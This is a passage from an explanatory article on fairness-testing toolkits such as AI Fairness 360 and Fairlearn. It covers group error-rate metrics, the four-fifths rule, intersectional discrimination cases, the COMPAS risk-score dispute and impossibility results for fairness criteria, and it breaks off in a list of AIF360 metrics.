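# Bias-testing toolkits for machine learning, and why bias can hide in combinations of attributes

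## Groups, error rates and the legal tests, 1976 to 1989

Bias-testing toolkits are software libraries that compare how a machine-learning model treats different groups of people. A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Two of the best-known toolkits are IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. The user supplies the model's decisions and a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which people should not be treated worse. The software then computes how often each group gets the favorable decision and how often the model is wrong about its members. Both toolkits also offer methods for narrowing the gaps between groups.

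Bias tests usually check one attribute at a time, comparing women with men, then Black applicants with white applicants. A model can pass both tests and still treat Black women far worse than anyone else. American lawyers were already arguing over the same problem in human decisions in the 1970s. The toolkits later borrowed some of their vocabulary from the same body of law, including "disparate impact" and the 80% threshold often used with it.

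### Five rates from one set of decisions

Suppose a bank's model decides on loans for 100 men and 100 women, and the bank knows who would have repaid. A positive decision is an approval, and a positive outcome is repayment.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay (true positives, TP) | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default (false positives, FP) | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, would repay (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 8 |
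| Refused, would default (true negatives, TN) | 28 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Nearly every measure in the toolkits starts from these four counts. Five rates do most of the work.

| Rate | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group approved | (TP + FP) / total | 60/100 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Base rate: share of the group who would repay | (TP + FN) / total | 60/100 = 60% | 40/100 = 40% |
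| True positive rate: share of the repayers approved | TP / (TP + FN) | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| False positive rate: share of the defaulters approved | FP / (FP + TN) | 12/40 = 30% | 8/60 = 13% |
| Positive predictive value: share of the approved who would repay | TP / (TP + FP) | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |

For both men and women, the model approves 80% of those who would repay, and 80% of those it approves would repay. But it approves 60% of the men and only 40% of the women, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. It also fails equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, because it approves 30% of the men who would default and only 13% of the women who would. These rates don't show whether the bank has wronged anybody. The women in the example have a lower base rate of repayment. Some people will think this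 fully explains the gap in approvals, while others will want to know why the base rate is lower and whether some earlier unfairness produced it.

A "positive" label can be good or bad for the person who receives it. In lending it is the label people want, but a model that predicts crime usually gives it to the people it marks as dangerous, so a false positive harms the person. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can compute the selection rate and the positive predictive value from its own records, but for the base rate and both error rates it has to guess how the refused applicants would have behaved or use a data set that records everyone's outcome.

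Many models produce a score, which becomes a decision only when somebody sets a cutoff. The scores are calibrated if about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out positive, about 40% of those with a score of 0.4, and so on. Calibration needs to hold within each group as well as overall. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans and all receive a repayment score of 0.7, and 40 of the men repay but only 30 of the women. The score is right for the hundred as a whole, since 70 of them repaid, but it is too low for the men and too high for the women. Calibration is easy to confuse with positive predictive value, which is the share of everyone above the cutoff who turn out positive. That share changes when the lender moves the cutoff, whereas calibration is measured separately at each score and doesn't depend on the cutoff.

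### Group fairness and individual fairness

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration within groups are all forms of group fairness: each compares a statistic for one group with the same statistic for another. Individual fairness is a different demand, that people who are alike in the respects relevant to a decision should get like treatment. To make this exact, one chooses a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants x and y, small when they are similarly qualified, and requires that their chances of approval, f(x) and f(y), differ by no more than that distance:

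|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Group fairness and individual fairness can each hold without the other. If a bank approved the 40 most creditworthy men out of 100 and chose 40 women out of 100 by lot, the selection rates would be equal, but the bank would have refused some women with excellent credit in favor of women with poor credit. A bank that looks only at income and gives the same answer to people with the same income treats individuals fairly, if income is the agreed measure of similarity. It may still approve far fewer women if women in that town earn less.

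The hard part of individual fairness is defining the distance between two applicants, which means deciding which differences count and how much. Most of the moral disagreement is about that choice. Group measures need only counts and a list of groups, so they are much easier to compute. Somebody still has to choose the groups, though, and the legal history largely concerns disputes over which ones to include.

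### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the law covers more than deliberate exclusion. A test or job requirement that looks neutral is also unlawful if it disproportionately screens out one group and the employer cannot justify it. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Enforcement officials then had to decide how big a difference in hiring rates should get their attention.

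Four federal agencies issued joint guidelines on August 25, 1978, in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the main enforcer of Title VII. Under section 4D, as printed by the EEOC (2024), the agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths, or 80%, of the highest group's rate.

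The agencies worked through the calculation in the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, which they issued the following year. An employer has 80 white applicants and hires 48 of them, a selection rate of 60%. It has 40 Black applicants and hires 12, a rate of 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio:

30% / 60% = 0.50

That is well under 0.80, so the figures usually indicate adverse impact. With more than two groups, each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants, the ratios for the last three are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only the American Indian ratio is below 0.80. The bank's loan model, though outside employment law, would have a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. AI Fairness 360 computes the same kind of ratio under the name "disparate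 impact".

The agencies called this a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", and their own examples show that it can be wrong in both directions. Suppose an employer turns away anyone with an arrest record, and nationally this disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, so the policy passes. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, and the estimate is based on large numbers, so the agencies said they would treat the policy as having an adverse impact. The ratio stays high because, when nearly everyone is accepted, even a large relative difference in rejection rates has little effect on it.

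The opposite error comes from small numbers. An employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants has hiring rates of 20% and 15%, a ratio of 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. If it had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would have been 20% and the white rate just under 19%. The EEOC considered it generally inappropriate to act when swapping a single hire would reverse the gap, unless the lower rate persisted long enough to form a pattern.

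Unlike the ratio, a test of statistical significance accounts for sample size. For the loan model's 60 approvals in 100 against 40 in 100, a chi-square test (a standard check on whether two proportions differ by more than chance) gives a value of 8.0, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 200 tries. With only ten people in each group, and 6 approvals against 4, the ratio is still 0.67, but chance would produce such a gap more than one time in three. The agencies knew this but chose the ratio for ordinary use because, with few hires, a significance test often fails to confirm even a large, real difference. They kept significance tests for employers who make many selections.

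Officials used the four-fifths rule to decide where to investigate. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) criticizes computer scientists for turning this screening device into a definition of disparate impact. The paper separates three meanings of the term: the body of law, a finding by a court or regulator that somebody has broken it, and a ratio that software computes from a data set.

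A legal finding requires much more than the ratio. The plaintiff has to choose a population for comparison, and some cases have failed because the population was too broad. In Watkins and colleagues' example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, the population might be the residents of Brooklyn or those of all New York City. The plaintiff also needs a suitable statistical test and a causal link between the employer's practice and the gap. The employer can answer that the practice serves a business necessity, and the question then becomes whether a less discriminatory practice would have served as well. A ratio under 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning, and courts give more weight to significance tests. At one point Watkins and colleagues go further and call the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding. That seems too strong for the evidence they offer, since courts can give significance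 tests more weight and still give the ratio some.

They make a stronger case about how the rule changed as it moved into software. The guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest rate. The version that Michael Feldman and colleagues introduced to computer science in 2015 compares a minority with the majority. If a model approves 30% of the majority and 50% of a minority, the guidelines' method gives the majority a ratio of 0.60 and flags it, while the 2015 formula gives 1.67 and flags nothing. American officials also wrote the rule for employment decisions, but toolkits offer it for any decision. Watkins and colleagues looked at seven fairness tools in February 2022 and found that six, including AI Fairness 360, suggested an 80% threshold. Fairlearn was the exception, but they came across a data scientist who found no threshold there, went to AI Fairness 360 for one,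 and used 80%.

The EEOC, the guidelines' main sponsor, has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gives November 2026 as the projected date for final action on one part of the plan.

One entry in the 1979 document addresses whether an employer should compare men with women and Black applicants with white ones separately, or compare the combined groups of white men, white women, Black men and Black women. The EEOC answered that the separate comparisons were enough. The agencies wrote that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was "unlikely to have an impact against a subgroup", so employers did not have to make the finer comparison. They added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. But they offered no data to support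 the word "unlikely", and simple arithmetic shows how the assumption can fail. Researchers applied that arithmetic to machine-learning models in 2018.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

A federal court in Missouri had considered such a subgroup two years before the guidelines. Five Black women, led by Emma DeGraffenreid, sued General Motors and the United Automobile Workers over layoffs at the company's St. Louis assembly plant. The facts were largely undisputed, and the fullest account of them is in the Eighth Circuit's appeal decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977).

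Until May 1, 1970, GM kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. In its defense, the company cited state laws that limited women's working hours and barred employers from having them work around moving machinery. Some women worked in the plant's "cushion room", where GM made seats and upholstery, but none of them were Black. Before 1970, GM employed only one Black woman in St. Louis, as a janitor.

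GM then began hiring Black women for hourly production work, taking on 6 in 1970 and 11 in 1971. It hired no more until 1973, when it added 137. Late that year, Black women held 155 of the plant's roughly 8,500 jobs, a little under 2%. The judges had population figures showing that Black women made up nearly 22% of metropolitan St. Louis.

In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut the plant's workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union contract required it to lay off the most recently hired first, and the cuts reached people hired after May 24, 1968. All the Black women except the janitor lost their jobs. DeGraffenreid had first applied in 1968, but GM did not hire her until June 12, 1973, and it laid her off seven months later. The women argued that GM had shut them out while other people were building up seniority, and that the layoff rule therefore continued the effects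 of that exclusion.

Judge Wangelin of the Eastern District of Missouri decided *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* on May 4, 1976. He considered the sex and race parts of the claim separately. On sex, he found that GM had hired women before Title VII took effect, so the seniority system had no past discrimination against women to perpetuate. He also accepted that the Missouri laws protected the company, and he rejected as unsupported several plaintiffs' statements that GM's practices had deterred them from applying in the 1960s. On race, he thought the women had a viable claim but wanted it joined to *Mosley v. General Motors*, which was pending before a different judge. When that judge refused, Wangelin dismissed the entire suit.

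The judge ruled that the women could sue for race discrimination, sex discrimination, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both". Neither he nor the plaintiffs could find a decision that treated Black women as a separate protected class. He reasoned that combining the two grounds would create a "super-remedy" broader than the drafters of the statutes had intended, and would give Black women greater standing than, say, a Black man. He also wrote that courts would open Pandora's box if they allowed new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

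The Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, but it upheld the result on the Title VII claims because the Supreme Court had just held that a neutral seniority system is lawful even if it preserves the effects of discrimination from before the Act. It sent part of the case back to the lower court. Other courts disagreed about the combined claim. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court concluded that Title VII does protect Black women as such. The 1976 ruling mattered less as a precedent than as an unusually plain statement of the view that race and sex discrimination should be considered separately.

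### Crenshaw's argument

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw took up that way of thinking in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the essay that gave the subject the word "intersectionality". She begins with what the Missouri court had treated as evidence. The court looked for sex discrimination in GM's treatment of women and found that the company employed women, but those women were white. It directed the race claim into a case about discrimination against Black workers generally, in which the seniority system was never at issue. A policy that harmed Black women in particular could therefore go unrecognized as either sex or race discrimination.

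Crenshaw calls this a single-axis framework. The court based its idea of sex discrimination on the experience of white women and its idea of race discrimination on that of Black men, although the categories "women" and "Black people" appear to include everyone they name. Black women therefore had very little protection where their experience matched neither. Crenshaw argues more generally that the experience of people in this position is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", so studying the two separately and adding the results cannot capture it.

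The same distinction applies to software. A single-attribute group is everyone who shares one value of one protected attribute, such as all women or all Black applicants. A combined group is everyone who shares values of two or more, such as Black women or white men over 60. Technical papers often call this a "subgroup" or "intersectional group". Intersectional bias is worse treatment of a combined group, and tests on single-attribute groups can miss it.

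The court had feared giving Black women more than other people get. Crenshaw's sharpest reply is in a footnote about white men. A white man who sues for "reverse discrimination" is also making a claim that combines race and sex. If he had to argue race alone, the employer could point to the white women it had treated well, and if he had to argue sex alone, it could point to the Black men. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim on this ground, and courts seemed not to notice that it was a combined claim.

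She also shows that Black women could lose for the opposite reason. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), the plaintiff, a Black woman, claimed that the company discriminated by race and sex in promotions. The courts would not let her represent all the women at Hughes, because her complaint of discrimination against her as a Black woman raised doubts about whether she could represent white women. The plaintiff therefore had to prove her case with figures for Black women only. Between 1976 and 1979, Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory jobs, and white men held between 70.3 and 76.8%. There were no Black women in the top five labor grades. The court replied that two promotions would have brought Black women up to their expected share of the supervisory jobs, and that this shortfall was too small to establish disparate impact.

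The small-numbers problem from the four-fifths rule is more troublesome here. Caution about small samples is sound, since a gap of two people may well be luck. But a combined group is always smaller than the single-attribute groups it belongs to, so requiring large samples tends to disadvantage the very people whom the broader categories overlook. Moore could not use the overall statistics on women or on Black workers, which would have covered more people. In *Payne v. Travenol* (1982), two Black women sued over race discrimination, and the court would not let them represent Black men.

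Three cases cannot establish how often this happened. Crenshaw calls her own survey of them cursory and notes that some courts had ruled the other way. But the cases are good evidence of how a test that considers one attribute at a time can reject a claim without examining it. Crenshaw also argues that the framework itself must be rethought, because adding Black women to one built around other people's experience leaves its idea of discrimination unchanged. A toolkit can report results for Black women as a separate group, but it has no obvious way to revise the idea of discrimination behind its tests.

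The Missouri judge's remark about permutations raised the part of the dispute that computer scientists would later face most directly. The 1978 guidelines list two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, which makes ten combined groups. Adding four age bands makes forty, so a pool of 200 applicants would have an average of five people in each group.

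## The COMPAS dispute and why fairness metrics conflict, 2016 to 2017

In the discrimination cases of the 1970s and 1980s, the central question was which groups a court should compare. In a 2016 dispute over a criminal risk score, both sides compared the same two groups in the same data and calculated correctly, but they reached opposite conclusions because they had chosen different rates. Researchers soon proved that no score could fully satisfy both sides unless it predicted perfectly or the two groups reoffended equally often.

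### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer its questionnaire when they enter jail, and the county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10. The program's maker, Northpointe, calls 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Researchers later described the program as using 137 inputs, but Northpointe said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these concern a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score.

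*Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), called the software biased against Black people. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explained the method. The journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found a wrong match in just under 4%. The journalists counted defendants as reoffenders if police jailed them for a new offense within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

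To compare errors, ProPublica removed those with less than two years of information, which left 7,214 people. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, so the positive label here is the harmful one. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk, or one minus the true positive rate.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
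|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of the Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants low risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger relative gap.

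Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed the data and found that the odds of a false positive were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The odds were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge.

### Northpointe's reply

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe reported its own analysis of the data and rejected the finding of racial bias. It relied on what Chouldechova calls predictive parity, which means that the positive predictive value is the same for each group. ProPublica's own table comes close to meeting this test. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in twenty. The gap was wider among those with low scores, where 35% of Black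 defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. By this measure the labels were, if anything, slightly too lenient toward Black defendants.

Both calculations start from the 805 Black defendants who had medium or high scores and did not reoffend. ProPublica divided that number by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's test in effect divides it by the 2,174 Black defendants with medium or high scores, which gives 37%, close to the 41% for white defendants. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the 45%, because it is the chance of getting a damaging label by mistake. A judge has more use for the 37%, because a judge sees only the label and needs to know how often it is wrong.

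COMPAS did well on Northpointe's fairness test when defendants were compared by race, but not when they were compared by sex. Among defendants with high scores, ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, so a high score overstated women's risk of reoffending relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

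### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed why the two tests conflict when base rates differ. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. The model misses a share FNR of these reoffenders, so the number of true positives is

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Rearranging PPV = TP / (TP + FP) gives the number of false positives for each true positive:

FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

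FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any model and any group. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false positives.

Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 people each. A PPV of 0.6 means two false positives for every three true positives.

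| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| Reoffenders | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| True positives (65% of reoffenders) | 975 | 780 |
| False positives | 650 | 520 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group B has fewer reoffenders for the model to flag, so at the same PPV it has fewer false positives. Its false positive rate is lower still because those false positives are divided by a larger number of non-reoffenders. The loan model in the previous section had unequal false positive rates for the same reason.

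In Broward County the base rates were 51% and 39%, so a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates of some kind. But the identity does not explain the full gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had kept its predictive values and missed 37% of reoffenders in each group, which was its overall miss rate, the false positive rates would have been 39% and 28%. The difference between those rates is about half the gap that ProPublica found, though possibly no cutoffs on the real score would produce this combination.

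A designer has some choice about which equality to give up. Chouldechova considered keeping the PPV equal and lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level. That would have required COMPAS to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ between groups, for instance by using a different cutoff for each.

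She also worked out how unequal error rates could affect sentences. Suppose courts give one penalty to everyone above the cutoff and a lighter one to everyone below it. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between Black and white defendants is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties were twelve months and zero months, ProPublica's rates would mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended received about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

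### The theorem on risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once somebody has set a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: each score matches the share of people who turn out positive, in both groups.
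- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are versions of equal false positive and false negative rates that use average scores instead of yes-or-no labels. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

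The proof is short. Call the average score of negative people x and that of positive people y. Under the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to its number of positive people: ten people with a score of 0.7 contribute seven points, and seven of them turn out positive. For a group with base rate p, therefore,

(1 − p)x + py = p

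With base rates of 0.5 and 0.4, this simplifies to two equations:

x + y = 1

1.5x + y = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.5x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Every negative person gets a score of 0 and every positive person a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both groups give the same equation and other solutions are possible. For example, everyone could get the base rate as their score. This meets all three conditions, but a judge would learn nothing about any individual from it.

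The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it covers a judge's private estimates as well as software scores. It also applies to any two groups with different base rates, including combined groups such as Black women and white men. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score comes very close to meeting all three conditions, the base rates must be nearly equal or the prediction nearly perfect.

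### Demographic parity against equalized odds

Equalized odds also conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. A group's selection rate depends on how many of its members are truly positive and on how the model treats positive and negative people:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose a lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 40% of women would repay, the lender approves 60% of the men (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 50% of the women (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3). For any two groups with equal error rates, the gap in selection rates is

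(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

The gap in approval rates is zero only if the base rates are equal or the lender approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers. Perfect prediction removes the conflict between calibration and balance, but it widens this gap. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 60% of the men and 40% of the women, which would double the gap to 20 percentage points.

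### When near equality is enough

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that people who build and use models often accept roughly equal rates, and that even a small tolerance makes the metrics much easier to reconcile. When groups A and B above had exactly equal PPV and FNR, their false positive rates were 14 percentage points apart. If each rate can instead differ by up to five points, group A could have a PPV of 62.5% and an FNR of 37.5%, and group B a PPV of 57.5% and an FNR of 32.5%. The identity then gives false positive rates of 37.5% for A and 33.3% for B, so the groups are within five points of each other on all three rates.

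Bell and colleagues counted such combinations by computer, varying each rate in steps of one percentage point and trying many pairs of base rates. They found 3,640 workable combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, there were still many workable combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

They also tried five real data sets, on subjects including school exams, loan defaults and diabetes. This gave them 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected attribute. For each pairing, they looked for a set of people whom a model could select while keeping the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the PPV close across groups. Such a set existed for 29 of the 32 pairings.

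That figure makes the task look easier than it is. In the diabetes data, where 90% of the women and 45% of the men were positive, a solution existed only if the model selected between 5% and 10% of people. The search also used everyone's true outcome, which a real model would have to predict. Bell and colleagues therefore showed that suitable selections exist, but not how to find a model that makes them.

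Combined groups make the task harder. Suppose equal numbers of white men, Black men, white women and Black women apply for loans, and 70%, 50%, 50% and 30% of them, respectively, would repay. The base rates are 60% for men and 40% for women, and also 60% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants. The gap is 20 points by sex or by race, but 40 points between white men and Black women. If the PPV and the true positive rate are both 80% in all four groups, the lender approves 47% of the white men who would default and 9% of the Black women who would default.

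Bell and colleagues show that splitting groups into smaller ones never narrows the largest gap in base rates. The rate for all women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, so at least one of those two rates is at least as far from the men's rate as the women's average is. Splitting the men as well can widen the gap further. A developer who adds combined groups will usually have fewer models that pass on every measure, though some may remain.

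### Whether error rates should be equal at all

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object to the goal of equalizing error rates across groups. They argue that a court should estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and apply the same cutoff to everyone. The resulting error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they are poor evidence of discrimination.

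Suppose every defendant has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, the scores are exactly right, and a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants with a 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 20 | 8 |
| All who would not have reoffended | 60 | 72 |
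| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |

The court treats people of equal risk alike, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group C because more of its members are high-risk. The false negative rate is 25% in group C and 57% in group D, so the differences in both error rates run in the same direction as they did with COMPAS. The court could raise group D's false positive rate to 33%, matching group C's, by detaining 20 of group D's low-risk defendants, 16 of whom would not have reoffended. Alternatively, it could lower group C's rate to 11%, matching group D's, by releasing two-thirds of group C's high-risk defendants.

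Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether a court applies one standard to everyone depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the cutoff, but error rates also average in people far from it.

Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent rearrest for the Broward defendants and supposed that a court would detain everyone whose risk was above 25%. The most efficient way to equalize false positive rates would then be to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The 2018 paper prints these cutoffs in reverse, but it concludes that the rule would be too strict on white defendants and too lenient for Black communities, which is only consistent with the order given here.) They argue that much of the harm from releasing high-risk Black defendants would fall on Black communities, because most violent offenders know their victims.

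Black and white defendants can have different false positive rates even when a model predicts about equally well for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured their model's predictions with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants worse by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving everyone in the group the average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, where 0.5 is pure guessing. A court could therefore equalize false positive rates by discarding useful information about Black defendants.

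They also think calibration, which COMPAS's defenders had stressed, gives little protection. A bank could score applicants by neighborhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of the same neighborhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank could still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in neighborhoods with high default rates.

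Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to medicine in a much expanded version of the paper. In their American survey data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had diabetes. If doctors screened everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they would screen 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the white Americans, and the false positive rates would be 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would need cutoffs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white Americans would be tested unnecessarily.

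Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the most beneficial policy violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. The proof covers only exact equality, though they say the spirit of their criticism extends to approximate parity. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) shows that for well-behaved data and a fixed cutoff, more accurate models depart less, within a margin, from a single standard of risk, which is a further reason to pursue accuracy.

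The medical example is more persuasive because each patient bears the burden of the test and also gets its benefit, whereas detention harms the defendant largely for the benefit of other people. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who will not reoffend have done nothing to warrant the higher scores they receive as members of a higher-scoring group. In the example above, the single cutoff explains why harmless people in group C go to jail three times as often as those in group D, but it doesn't settle whether they should bear that burden. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that different cutoffs may be justified if detention does more harm in one group than in another.

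### Arrests as a measure of crime

The case for a single cutoff also depends on the scores measuring true risk. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute counted arrests, since nobody had a record of all the crimes defendants committed. Suppose half the defendants in each of two groups commit another crime, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40% and 30%. A score that matched the arrest records perfectly would rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. A calibration test would not expose the mistake, because it uses the same arrest records. The false positive rates would also be wrong, since offenders whom police never caught would count as people who did not reoffend.

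Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. She cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcome "label bias" and consider them perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

Their partial remedy is to predict outcomes that police record more evenly. They cite research in which the racial makeup of people arrested for violent crimes matched victims' descriptions of offenders. But for drug crimes, police are substantially more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic offenders than white people who commit the same offenses. This evidence supports their choice to study violent rearrests. It is less reassuring about the disputed COMPAS score, which Northpointe designed to predict any new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

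## What AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn measure, from 2018

By 2017 researchers had shown that a model usually cannot pass every fairness test at once. The toolkits that followed therefore offered many tests and left the choice to the user. IBM researchers released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018, and Microsoft began Fairlearn in May of that year. Both are free Python libraries that start from a table listing each person's true outcome, the model's prediction and one or more protected attributes.

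AIF360 compares two groups that the user names. Fairlearn splits the data into every group in a column and reports how much they differ. This design difference accounts for most cases in which the toolkits give different results for the same decisions.

### Two named groups in AIF360

Before AIF360 can compute its main metrics, the user has to choose which outcome is favorable and which people are privileged. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) defines a privileged group as one that has historically had a systematic advantage. In the paper's experiments with US census data, the favorable outcome was an income above $50,000. White people were the privileged racial group, and everyone else formed a single unprivileged group.

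Merging groups in this way can change the result. In an EEOC example, an employer hired 60% of white applicants and 51%, 48% and 45% of applicants from three other groups. If those three groups are equally large, their merged rate is 48%. The ratio to the white rate is then 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths threshold, although the lowest group fails on its own with a ratio of 0.75.

The choice of favorable outcome matters as much. For the COMPAS data, the IBM team made "did not reoffend" the favorable label. On ProPublica's counts, 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants received a low risk score, a ratio of 0.63. ProPublica had used "positive" for a medium or high score. A user who entered that label as favorable would get a ratio of 1.69, which in AIF360 means that Black defendants had the advantage. The names of the errors also switch, so people whom ProPublica counted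 as false positives, because they were rated risky but did not reoffend, are false negatives under IBM's choice.

### The main metrics

Four of AIF360's best-known metrics compare the rates of the two groups. Here u stands for the unprivileged group and p for the privileged one, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates:

- Statistical parity difference: selection rate(u) − selection rate(p)
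- Disparate impact: selection rate(u) / selection rate(p)
- Equal opportunity difference: TPR(u) − TPR(p)
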